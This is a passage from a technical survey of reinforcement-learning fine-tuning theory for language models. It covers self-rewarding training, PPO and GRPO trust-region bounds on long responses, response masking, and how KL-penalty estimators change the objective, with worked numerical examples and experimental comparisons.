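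The online method always optimises a main policy for the current best estimate of the reward. A second policy generates the other response in each pair and, unless the existing data already have good coverage, is chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible. The proof relies on a limit to the number of rounds in which uncertainty can exceed a given level, which is roughly proportional to the number of features, d. After more rounds than that, at least one policy must have come from a well-informed estimate, so the method gets close to the optimum in some round. However, J_β can still fall from one round to the next.

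In the two-token example, suppose the first round estimates all the rewards correctly and the second overestimates a successful B's reward as 7 instead of 5. J_β then drops from 0.723 to 0.305. An error of 0.2 would lower it by only 0.005, because J_β is nearly flat around its maximum and the reduction from a small error is roughly proportional to the error's square. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use this to prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T, for KL and several other penalties, if the true reward belongs to a known finite set. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/T, though again individual rounds can be worse than earlier ones.

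### When the model judges itself

Self-rewarding methods use the model being trained as its own judge. In the original 2024 version, Yuan and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to grade its own responses, then trained it with DPO on the results. He and colleagues report that its AlpacaEval win rate, not corrected for length, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% over three rounds. The average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters.

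Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simpler judge, which scores each response by its log-probability under the current policy. The current policy is also the reference. Their objective writes the price of KL as 1/β, but their loss and theorem treat it as β, the convention here. An exact update is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This makes likely responses more likely, and repeated rounds converge on the initial model's most probable response. In the two-token example with β = 1, the first round reduces the probability of a successful B from 0.005 to 0.00005. The expected log-probability rises, but the true raw reward falls from 0.275 to 0.253.

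The first theorem sets a limit on what one update can do. Let κ₀ be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely response. In the hardest cases, after an update with n examples, the policy still gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half on a fraction of prompts of order

√(κ₀ log|Π|/n)

where |Π| is the number of policies in the allowed class. For a 100-token response in which every token has probability 0.9, κ₀ is about 37,600, so a single update could need a very large dataset.

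The second theorem covers T rounds. It assumes that the network can represent each exact update and that β is at most of order 1/√n. Let c be the smallest probability that any policy, in any round, gives its favourite response to any prompt, and let g be the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The fraction of prompts on which the final favourite has probability 1 − δ or less is then at most of order

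(1/(gδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds, leaving an error that shrinks like 1/√n. But their definition of c includes the initial policy, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and the bound after one round is at most twice the bound after infinitely many. Leaving the initial policy out of c would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that the later policies are already confident.

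Even without this problem, the theorem would show only that the final model is confident, not that its most likely response is good. It also doesn't prove that confidence rises in every round.

### A standard that changes between rounds

Monotonic improvement depends on comparing all the policies under the same reward. If each round has its own judge, with reward r_t, the proximal-point argument shows only that π_{t+1} scores at least as well as π_t under r_t. The next comparison uses r_{t+1}, so the inequalities can't be chained to show improvement across rounds.

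Suppose that a model writes X or Y with equal probability. The first judge gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse. With β = 1 and a moving reference, the first round raises X's probability to 0.73 and the second returns it to 0.5. Each round raises the expected reward under its own judge by 0.23, yet the policy ends where it began. A fixed external judge prevents such cycles, even if its scores are a poor guide to quality. Refitting a reward model each round is less of a problem for Xiong and colleagues' theory, because the theory measures every policy against one true reward.

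SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), a 2024 algorithm, makes its objective depend on the policy in another way. It maximises the negative of the DPO loss on pairs of responses that the current policy generates, so a change in the weights alters both the responses and the log-ratios that score them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, note that the performance difference lemma no longer applies when the reward depends on the policy, and study the shape of the objective instead.

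Their version, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts γ KL(π_ref‖π), which, unlike the penalty in J_β, averages over the reference's responses. The proof assumes that the policy is like a network with only its last layer trainable, and that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. It also assumes that changing the weights in any direction noticeably changes the policy, and that gradient estimates are correct on average with limited noise. Without the extra penalty, Wu and colleagues can show that the objective has a single, well-rounded peak only where β times the distance from the starting weights is below about 0.174. A large enough γ extends this shape to the whole allowed region.

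Gradient ascent should then approach the maximum of the penalised objective, and Wu and colleagues claim that it gets within ε of that maximum using on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples. This bound applies at the end of training and gives no guarantee for each step. It also concerns the modified SAIL objective, so the theorem does not show that J_β or the raw reward is near its highest value.

The bound shrinks with more steps only if the upper limit on the objective's curvature is less than about 1.62 times the lower limit, which is unlikely for a language model. Standard results for functions with this shape don't need such a narrow range, so the restriction probably comes from the proof method.

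Experiments with Llama 3 8B suggest that the extra penalty helps in practice. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 chose SAIL-RevKL's response over the dataset's preferred one 34% of the time, compared with 23% for SAIL and 22% for DPO. When Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer, as the theory assumes, the rates were 13% for SAIL-RevKL with the best of three values of γ, 5% for SAIL and 0% for DPO.

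## Proximal Policy Optimization on long outputs: when the step guarantee stops applying

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) replaces TRPO's explicit KL limit with a simpler rule that works for ordinary gradient steps. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, PPO gives no further credit for changing it in the same direction. PPO and its variants are now the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning, including on mathematics and code, where a response can run to thousands of tokens. At that length, TRPO's theorem no longer guarantees that an update improves the policy. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to restore a guarantee with tighter bounds and new rules for discarding updates.

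### Clipping and group advantages

Let μ be the policy that wrote the training responses and π the policy in training. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under π to its probability under μ, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c) A)

Here A is the token's estimated advantage, c is often 0.2, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

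PPO originally estimated the advantage A with a value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a version of PPO.

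Suppose one of four responses is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in the right response has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones has −0.25. Suppose also that one token in the right response had probability 0.10 under μ. When its probability rises to 0.12, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the token's term in the objective rises from 0.75 to 0.90. At a probability of 0.15, the term would be 1.125 without clipping, but clipping holds it at 0.90, so the token contributes no gradient.

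For a token in a wrong response, the gradient becomes zero when the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio rises to 1.5, for example, the minimum is the unclipped term, −0.375, and the gradient pushes the token's probability back down. PPO therefore ignores only the updates that would move a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved.

### What clipping leaves uncontrolled

Clipping removes a token's gradient, but the token's probability can still change. If π and μ are identical at the start of a round, every ratio is 1 and PPO clips nothing in the first gradient step, however large that step is. Once a token's ratio has left the range and its gradient is zero, its term in the objective does not push the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can move it further because all tokens share the same weights. The objective has no term for tokens that could have been sampled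 from μ but were not.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how far the distribution has moved. The total variation distance at a prefix is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from μ, but PPO checks |ρ − 1| only at the one token sampled. Qi and colleagues give two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, just inside the clipping range, although 19% of the probability has moved. The other tokens then have an average ratio of 20, but together they are sampled only 1% of the time, so the sampled ratio is rarely outside the range.

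Small changes also add up over a long response. Suppose that at every step μ chooses between two equally likely tokens, and π chooses one of them with probability 0.6. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which are within the limits, so PPO clips nothing. But after 1,000 tokens the KL between the two policies is about 20 nats, and the total variation distance between their response distributions is above 0.99, which means the distributions barely overlap.

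### Sampling and training with different policies

In most training systems, one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) describes three causes of this mismatch.

The first is numerical. Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and fast inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang order and round their calculations differently from training programs such as Megatron-LM. They may store intermediate results in 8 bits where the training program uses 16 or 32. The differences are tiny for one token but build up as the response gets longer.

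In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference between the sampling and training programs can greatly change a token's probability. These models score their many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the model uses. Some developers record the experts used during sampling and make the training program use the same ones, a technique called rollout router replay.

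The third cause is stale samples. To save time, developers often reuse a batch of responses for several gradient steps, or let sampling continue while the weights change, so the responses come from an older policy.

The mismatch can turn PPO's one-sided clipping into a source of instability. If the inference program gives a token probability 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. In a wrong response PPO leaves this ratio unclipped, as it does any ratio above the range, so a rounding error multiplies the gradient by 900. (Li and colleagues' version of this example has the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the ratio 1/900.)

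A mismatch between the training and inference programs also breaks the argument that links one round to the next. In TRPO's proof, each round's new policy is the next round's old policy. With a mismatch, we can prove at best that the trained policy earns more reward than μ, the policy that generated the batch. The next batch comes from the inference program's version of the trained policy, which may earn less.

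### The bound at 4,096 tokens

Without discounting, TRPO's theorem permits no change of policy. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (March 2026) gives the largest total variation distance that the theorem allows at any state as (1−γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1. According to the paper, this rules out TRPO's particular radius, not trust regions in general. Adding discounting does not solve the problem for long outputs, because at γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives after 4,096 tokens would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁸. The extension to other divergences by Cai and colleagues does not solve it either, because it keeps TRPO's factor of 1/(1−γ)².

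That factor is infinite at γ = 1 because the theorem allows for episodes that never end. If every response has at most T tokens and the reward lies between 0 and 1, a finite bound exists. Let R(π) be the expected raw reward, D the largest total variation distance between μ and π at any prefix, and L the surrogate's predicted gain:

L = E[r(y) Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)], averaging over responses that μ writes

|R(π) − R(μ) − L| ≤ 2T(T−1)D²

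The proof follows TRPO's. By token t, the two policies' distributions over prefixes differ by at most (t−1)D. Summing the resulting errors over all tokens gives a bound that grows with the square of the response's length.

If δ is the largest KL(μ‖π) at any prefix, Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into T(T−1)δ. Li and colleagues evaluate it for a response of 4,096 tokens with δ = 0.0001, a very small change at each token. The resulting bound is 1,677, far above the maximum reward of 1.

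### Tighter bounds

Li and colleagues improve on this mainly by using the fact that KL adds up over tokens. The KL between the two distributions over prefixes is at most (t−1)δ, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most √((t−1)δ/2). This grows with the square root of the position, and the total error becomes

(4/3) T^(3/2) δ

or 35.0 in the same example. Another bound uses K, the total KL over a whole response, and is 2T√(δK). It is the better one when most tokens hardly change. Li and colleagues set K = 0.01 in their example, although 4,096 tokens with a KL of 0.0001 each could give 0.41, and at that value this bound would be 52.

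They also derive versions that use total variation distances directly, which are smaller when Pinsker's inequality is loose. Their adaptive bound replaces the largest distance with the average at each position, though it still uses the largest one to limit what happens in the rest of the response. All the bounds hold at once, so one can take the smallest:

| Bound | From KL alone | With total variation distances as well |
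|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with no distance allowed to exceed 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square-root growth of the prefix distance | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Total over the whole response | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive, worst case | 35.0 | 24.7 |

The last column assumes a largest distance of 0.005 at any token and a distance of 0.05 between the distributions over whole responses.

Li and colleagues call the result the first non-vacuous guarantee for long outputs. Their best figure in this example, 4.1, is 409 times smaller than the classical 1,677, but it is still more than four times the largest possible reward, so it is vacuous by the standard they apply to the classical figure. The example's assumptions already imply a tighter limit than the bound does. If the distributions over whole responses are 0.05 apart, the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05 in either direction.

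To guarantee an improvement, the predicted gain L must exceed the bound. The terms ρₜ − 1 average zero at every prefix, so their sum has a variance of about 2K when each token's probability changes by only a small proportion. With a reward between 0 and 1, L is then at most about √(K/2). In the example this is 0.07, while the bound is 4.1, so no such update is guaranteed to be an improvement.

The tighter bounds help when steps are much smaller. If the KL is the same at every token, the largest gain that the (4/3)T^(3/2)δ bound could guarantee in one update is about 3/(32√T), or 0.0015 at 4,096 tokens. The classical bound could guarantee at most 1/(8T), or 0.00003. But reaching 0.0015 requires an update in the best possible direction with a KL of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per token, about 24,000 times smaller than in the worked example.

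Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, use an average distance instead of a maximum. They train a small model to imitate a larger one, using the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as the reward for each token, and assume that every response ends within T tokens. Their penalty is proportional to T times the average total variation distance over the prefixes that the old policy visits. This penalty exceeds any possible predicted gain unless the average distance is below 1/(2T), which is about 0.00012 when T = 4,096. A large change at a rare prefix therefore no longer rules out a guarantee by itself, but the average change must still be very small.

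### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues pair their bounds with a training rule called Trust Region Masking. The inference program stores its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token, so the training program can compute the exact KL between those probabilities and its own. If any token's KL exceeds a threshold, the rule drops the entire response from the gradient. It still divides the gradient by the full number of responses in the batch, so a dropped response counts as zero.

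Li and colleagues drop whole responses because removing one token's gradient leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They recognise that removing a response doesn't bring the policies closer either. Their theorem requires the KL to be within the threshold at every prefix the policies can reach, including those that nobody sampled. If the rule drops a response, that condition is false and the bound doesn't apply. They conclude that masking tests the condition and protects the gradient from extreme ratios. They recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%, but by their own argument a single rejection is enough to refute the condition.

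They also prove a version of the guarantee without the condition. It subtracts the rejection rate, the distance between the policies' distributions over whole responses, and an error term for the accepted responses from the gain predicted by the masked surrogate. With 30% of responses rejected, the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.3 to guarantee any improvement. Even if the rule accepts only responses in which every log-ratio is within 0.01 of zero, the error term grows in proportion to exp(0.01 × remaining tokens), a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷ at the start of a 4,096-token response.

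The rule rejects long responses more often because they have more tokens that could break the limit. If each token breaks it with probability 0.0001, the rule keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 37% of 10,000-token ones. For reasoning tasks, where correct solutions may need more steps, this could teach the model to stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore suggest variants that average the deviation over the response, though these give a weaker guarantee.

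The masking experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem, using vLLM for sampling and a different program for training. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition, averaged over 32 attempts, is reported as curves without final scores. PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between sampling and training and lowered accuracy compared with leaving the ratios unclipped. Training stayed stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest KL in a response or 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither kept training stable on its own, but using both did.

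This is useful evidence that masking steadies training, but it doesn't test the theorem. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example, and the bound based on that limit alone is about 2,600 for a 4,096-token response.

### Masking by divergence

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), removes gradients token by token, as PPO does, but uses a different test. It removes a token's gradient if the update would move the token's probability further from its value under μ and the divergence between the two policies at that prefix exceeds a threshold. Because storing the whole distribution takes a lot of memory, they use one of two approximations. The binary version computes |π − μ| for the sampled token only. The top-K version also tracks the most probable tokens, usually 20, and groups the rest together.

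In the earlier examples, a threshold of 0.15 on the binary distance allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks a further fall from 0.80, whereas clipping does the opposite. Both approximations can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it. If the sampled token keeps its probability of 0.1 while two other tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 exchange them, the binary distance is 0 and the true distance is 0.7. The top-K approximation misses less of the change, since the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one training run and 99.9% after 100 steps.

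Qi and colleagues support the method with two bounds for responses of at most T tokens, without discounting, when the reward is at most ξ in size. One is the squared bound above, multiplied by ξ. The other avoids the square of the length:

R(π) − R(μ) ≥ L − 4ξS

where S is the expected sum, over the tokens of a response that μ writes, of the total variation distance at each prefix. They say that this form suits long responses better and is closer to what PPO and DPPO control.

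This bound can never guarantee an improvement, though. The predicted gain at each prefix is at most 2ξ times the distance there, so L is at most 2ξS and the right-hand side is at most −2ξS. The bound also adds nothing as a limit on losses, because the distance between the distributions over whole responses is at most S, which already implies that the reward cannot fall by more than 2ξS.

The case for DPPO therefore rests on its experiments. In a stability test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on these problems, and DPPO came close. Two methods with no trust region collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. A method that clips against probabilities recomputed by the training program also collapsed, and so did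 DPPO when Qi and colleagues made it use the recomputed probabilities. This agrees with the theory, in which the distance is measured from the policy that generated the responses. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

They then looked for the updates that destabilise training. Starting from a method with no trust region, they blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a wrong response. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5% of the total, kept training stable, but a limit of 0.8 did not. They suggest that penalising a high-probability token can damage the model's knowledge.

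Clipping also slows learning. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing the clip for tokens with probability below 0.1 made GRPO learn substantially faster. In a separate run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that GRPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which help structure an argument.

In five larger mathematics experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores, again reported as curves. GRPO collapsed in one of these experiments. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO did better without router replay than the other methods did with it. For general instruction following, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a learned reward model. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.39% to 77.05% with GRPO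 and to 80.90% with DPPO.

Cai and colleagues provide a comparison from a separate group. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rule and tested it on four mathematics competitions and four programming benchmarks, averaging eight attempts at each question:

| Rule | Limit on a sampled token | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
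| DAPO, a GRPO variant | Ratio from 0.8 to about 1.25 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO, binary | Change in probability of at most 0.2 | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Cai and colleagues' best rule | Old probability × size of log-ratio of at most 0.22 | 41.5 | 59.7 |

DPPO beat GRPO by 11.3 points on mathematics but by only 1.4 on programming, where DPPO was slightly behind DAPO. Limits that account for a token's old probability generally did better than limits on the ratio alone. All four rules remove gradients, and none bounds the distance between the policies.

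### Bounds for the recipes in use

None of this work identifies a deployed training recipe that satisfies a non-trivial bound, and the settings it reports are far from satisfying one. DPPO's larger experiments allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and used a threshold of 0.2. Even if the threshold limited the distance at every prefix, the squared bound would allow an error of about 21 million on a reward of at most 1.

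Even with much smaller steps, a developer would have trouble showing that a bound applied. Li and colleagues state their bounds in terms of the largest divergence at any prefix the policy can reach, and prove that no average can replace it. As with TRPO's limit on the average KL, a batch of samples can miss a rare prefix where the policies differ sharply. Measurements on sampled responses can therefore show that a recipe violates the condition but cannot prove that it satisfies it.

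## The KL penalty in GRPO: how the computed term can change the objective

The original GRPO algorithm penalises distance from a fixed reference policy, separately from its clipping, which compares the policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses. The penalty looks like the KL term in J_β. Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so GRPO estimates it from sampled tokens. The estimate is correct on average, but its average gradient is that of a different penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). Training therefore moves towards a policy other than π*, and proofs about J_β do not apply to this training.

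### Three estimates of one divergence

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman described three estimates of KL(π‖π_ref), each computed from a token or response y that π samples:

k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

k2 = ½ (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²

k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log(π_ref(y)/π(y))

The average of k1 is the KL by definition. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1, which averages zero under π, so k3 has the same average. k2 is only an approximation, accurate when the two policies are close. For the optimal policy in the two-token example, with β = 1, the estimates are:

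| Response | Probability under π* | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B, then success | 0.360 | 4.28 | 9.14 | 3.29 |
| B, then failure | 0.240 | −0.72 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Average | | 1.28 | 3.36 | 1.28 |

k3 is never negative and usually varies less. Its standard deviation here is 1.52, against 2.26 for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that this advantage can disappear when the policies differ greatly, because the ratio π_ref/π can then have infinite variance.

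*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses a different method, Rao–Blackwellisation, to reduce variance. It replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each sampled prefix.

### Subtracting the estimate or differentiating it

A developer can use any of these estimates in the reward or in the loss. PPO for language models usually subtracts βk1 from the reward without differentiating it, while GRPO adds βk3 to the loss and differentiates it.

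The choice matters because a change in the weights affects the KL twice. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the full gradient of an estimate's average is

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate gives only the first term, because the software treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the second term.

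Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what the first term is for each estimate, when π itself wrote the samples:

- For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π(y). Its average is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = 0, because the probabilities always add up to one.
- For k2, ∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y). Its average is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), even though k2 misestimates the KL itself.
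- For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y). The 1 averages out, leaving −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

So k1 as a loss has no average effect and only adds noise. k1 works correctly in the reward because the term this placement leaves out is zero. Liu and colleagues say the equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss was previously unrecognised, but Tang and Munos had given both gradients four months earlier.

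Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 incidental. The term π_ref/π − 1 is there to reduce variance, and multiplying it by any constant leaves k3's average unchanged. But the same constant multiplies the gradient of the loss, so a constant chosen to reduce noise also determines the strength of the penalty.

The two gradients nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference, but they differ a lot when it is further away. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference does, the correct multiplier on ∇log π is log 100, or 4.6, while k3's is 0.99. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3's is −99.

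*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a hybrid KL term with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. The training log then shows an unbiased KL estimate, and the update follows the intended penalty at each token.

### A different best policy

Suppose each response is a single choice and the loss uses k3. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π)

To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero. This gives r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, so

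π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up. The exponential in the formula for π* has gone.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the k3 penalty can restrict the policy less or more than the intended penalty, depending on β. With a reference that is right 10% of the time, replacing the penalty in J_β with the k3 penalty raises the best policy's success rate from 23% to 32% at β = 1, but lowers it from 99.96% to 91% at β = 0.1. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference's responses, so it penalises the policy for making any of them rare, including wrong ones.

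### Losses added up token by token

Language-model training usually sums the estimates over tokens, which causes a separate error. Each token choice affects later prefixes, and so how much KL the rest of the response adds. A loss that differentiates each token's estimate separately leaves this effect out of the gradient, even when it uses k2. Liu and colleagues' equivalence treats the whole response as one action, so it does not apply to a sum of token-level losses.

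The two-token example shows the size of both errors. The table gives the policies at which training would settle with β = 1, exact averages and an adjustable score for every token at every prefix:

| Penalty | Probability of B | Success after B | Raw reward | KL from reference | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.723 |
| k2 as a loss, per token | 0.92 | 0.60 | 2.81 | 2.36 | 0.451 |
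| k3 as a loss, whole response | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.01 | 3.67 | 0.332 |
| k3 as a loss, per token | 0.88 | 0.80 | 3.58 | 3.13 | 0.452 |
| k1 as a loss, or no penalty | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.30 | −0.298 |

Training with k2 produces the same policy that Iterative Value Refinement reaches when it reweights the original reference policy by raw values, because both methods exclude the KL of later tokens from a token's value. If training starts at π* and uses k3, J_β falls even with exact gradients.

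The gradients of the token-level losses may not be the gradient of any objective. The first token's part of the penalty gradient does not depend on what the policy does after B, but the second token's part grows with the probability of B. The gradient of a single function cannot have this asymmetry, so there would be no objective whose monotonic improvement could be proved. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues warn in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that updates of this kind need not be stable near an optimum.

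The original GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also changes the KL penalty's weight relative to the reward, because it rescales only the reward. With a success rate of p and a large group, this multiplies the effective β for a prompt by √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore becomes relatively weaker as the success rate approaches 1.

Reusing responses from an earlier policy μ adds another bias, because none of the usual estimates then has the right average gradient without a correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weighting each version needs. According to Shah and colleagues, the correction for a single token is to multiply k1 or k3 by the ratio of π to μ and differentiate the product. This also repairs the loss when μ and π are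 the same, because the ratio is then 1 but its gradient is not zero and supplies the missing term. For whole responses, the corresponding ratio varies greatly with length.

### Tests of the corrections

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a problem with 100 possible responses. With the k3 loss, the policy converged to βπ_ref/(λ − r), as the formula predicts. With the correct gradient, it came closer to π* as they used more samples. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suggest that the policy stayed too close to the reference for the difference to matter.

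The choice of KL gradient did matter when the 8B model was trained to imitate a 70B one, because the two policies start far apart. The k3 loss made little progress in reducing the KL divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster.

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as KL losses in GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with β = 0.5. Training with k1 was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made the reward less variable. Both gave lower reward than training with no penalty. They conclude that k2 is the better regulariser, but it may simply be a stronger penalty than k3 at the same β.

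The broadest comparison comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimate and position | Correct average gradient | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | No | Stable |

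With k1 as a loss, the Llama model was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. The Qwen model was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper contradicts itself about whether it was stable at 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the instability comes from noise in the loss's gradient, which averages zero.

They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and variance, but the gradient formula gives a more specific reason. In the reward, k3 acts as a penalty of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), which has no lower bound, so the policy can always gain by making one of the reference's tokens rarer. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.01 under the policy. Then k1 is −3.9, which raises the reward for this token and helps restore it, whereas k3 is 45, which lowers the reward and makes the token rarer still.

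Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 as a loss was:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to the unbiased gradient. The comparison again uses the same β for both estimators, and lower β gave higher accuracy in each case. At small β, k3's best policy keeps more of the reference's wrong answers, so some of the gain could come from k3 restricting the policy more tightly. Comparing the estimators at equal KL would separate the two explanations.

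### Clipping the log-ratio

Some developers limit the influence of extreme samples by clipping each log-ratio to between −τ and τ before averaging. This is separate from PPO's clipping. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in estimating a policy's true regularised objective from n prompts with K responses each. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling part of their bound is

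(1 + 2βτ) α, where α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))

with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller τ reduces it. But clipping also adds an error of up to β times the average amount clipped, and no amount of extra data removes this. A separate term covers errors in the reward model.

In the two-token example, clipping at τ = 2 reduces the estimated KL of π* from 1.28 to 0.46. Clipping also changes the best policy. The penalty on a successful B is now at most 2, however likely that response becomes, so its net reward is at least 3, while no other response's can exceed 2.5. The clipped objective is therefore highest when the policy always writes B and succeeds, which is also the result of training with no penalty.

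Tang and colleagues balance the two errors by choosing τ so that a fraction 2α of the log-ratios exceed it. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses each and 95% confidence, this rule clips about 13% of the log-ratios. With 16 prompts or fewer, it sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty.

The rule can fail badly between these extremes. With 100 prompts that all behaved like the two-token example, it would choose τ = 0.72, and the estimated KL of π* would be about zero. The rule minimises a worst-case bound on an estimate for a fixed policy, so it is a doubtful guide to setting the penalty during training. The paper's main text reports no test of the rule on a model.

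### Keeping, dropping or resetting the reference

Published training recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, was trained with k1 in the reward, and DeepSeek-R1 was trained using GRPO with k3 as a loss. Tang and Munos found that the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct include losses that differentiate a KL estimate. Liu and colleagues report that DAPO removes the penalty to improve performance on tasks with checkable answers. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, keeps the penalty, using k2 as a loss, but periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer one.

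Each choice changes which quantity could be proved to improve. With a fixed reference and the correct gradient, a small enough exact step raises J_β. Without the penalty, the objective is the raw reward.

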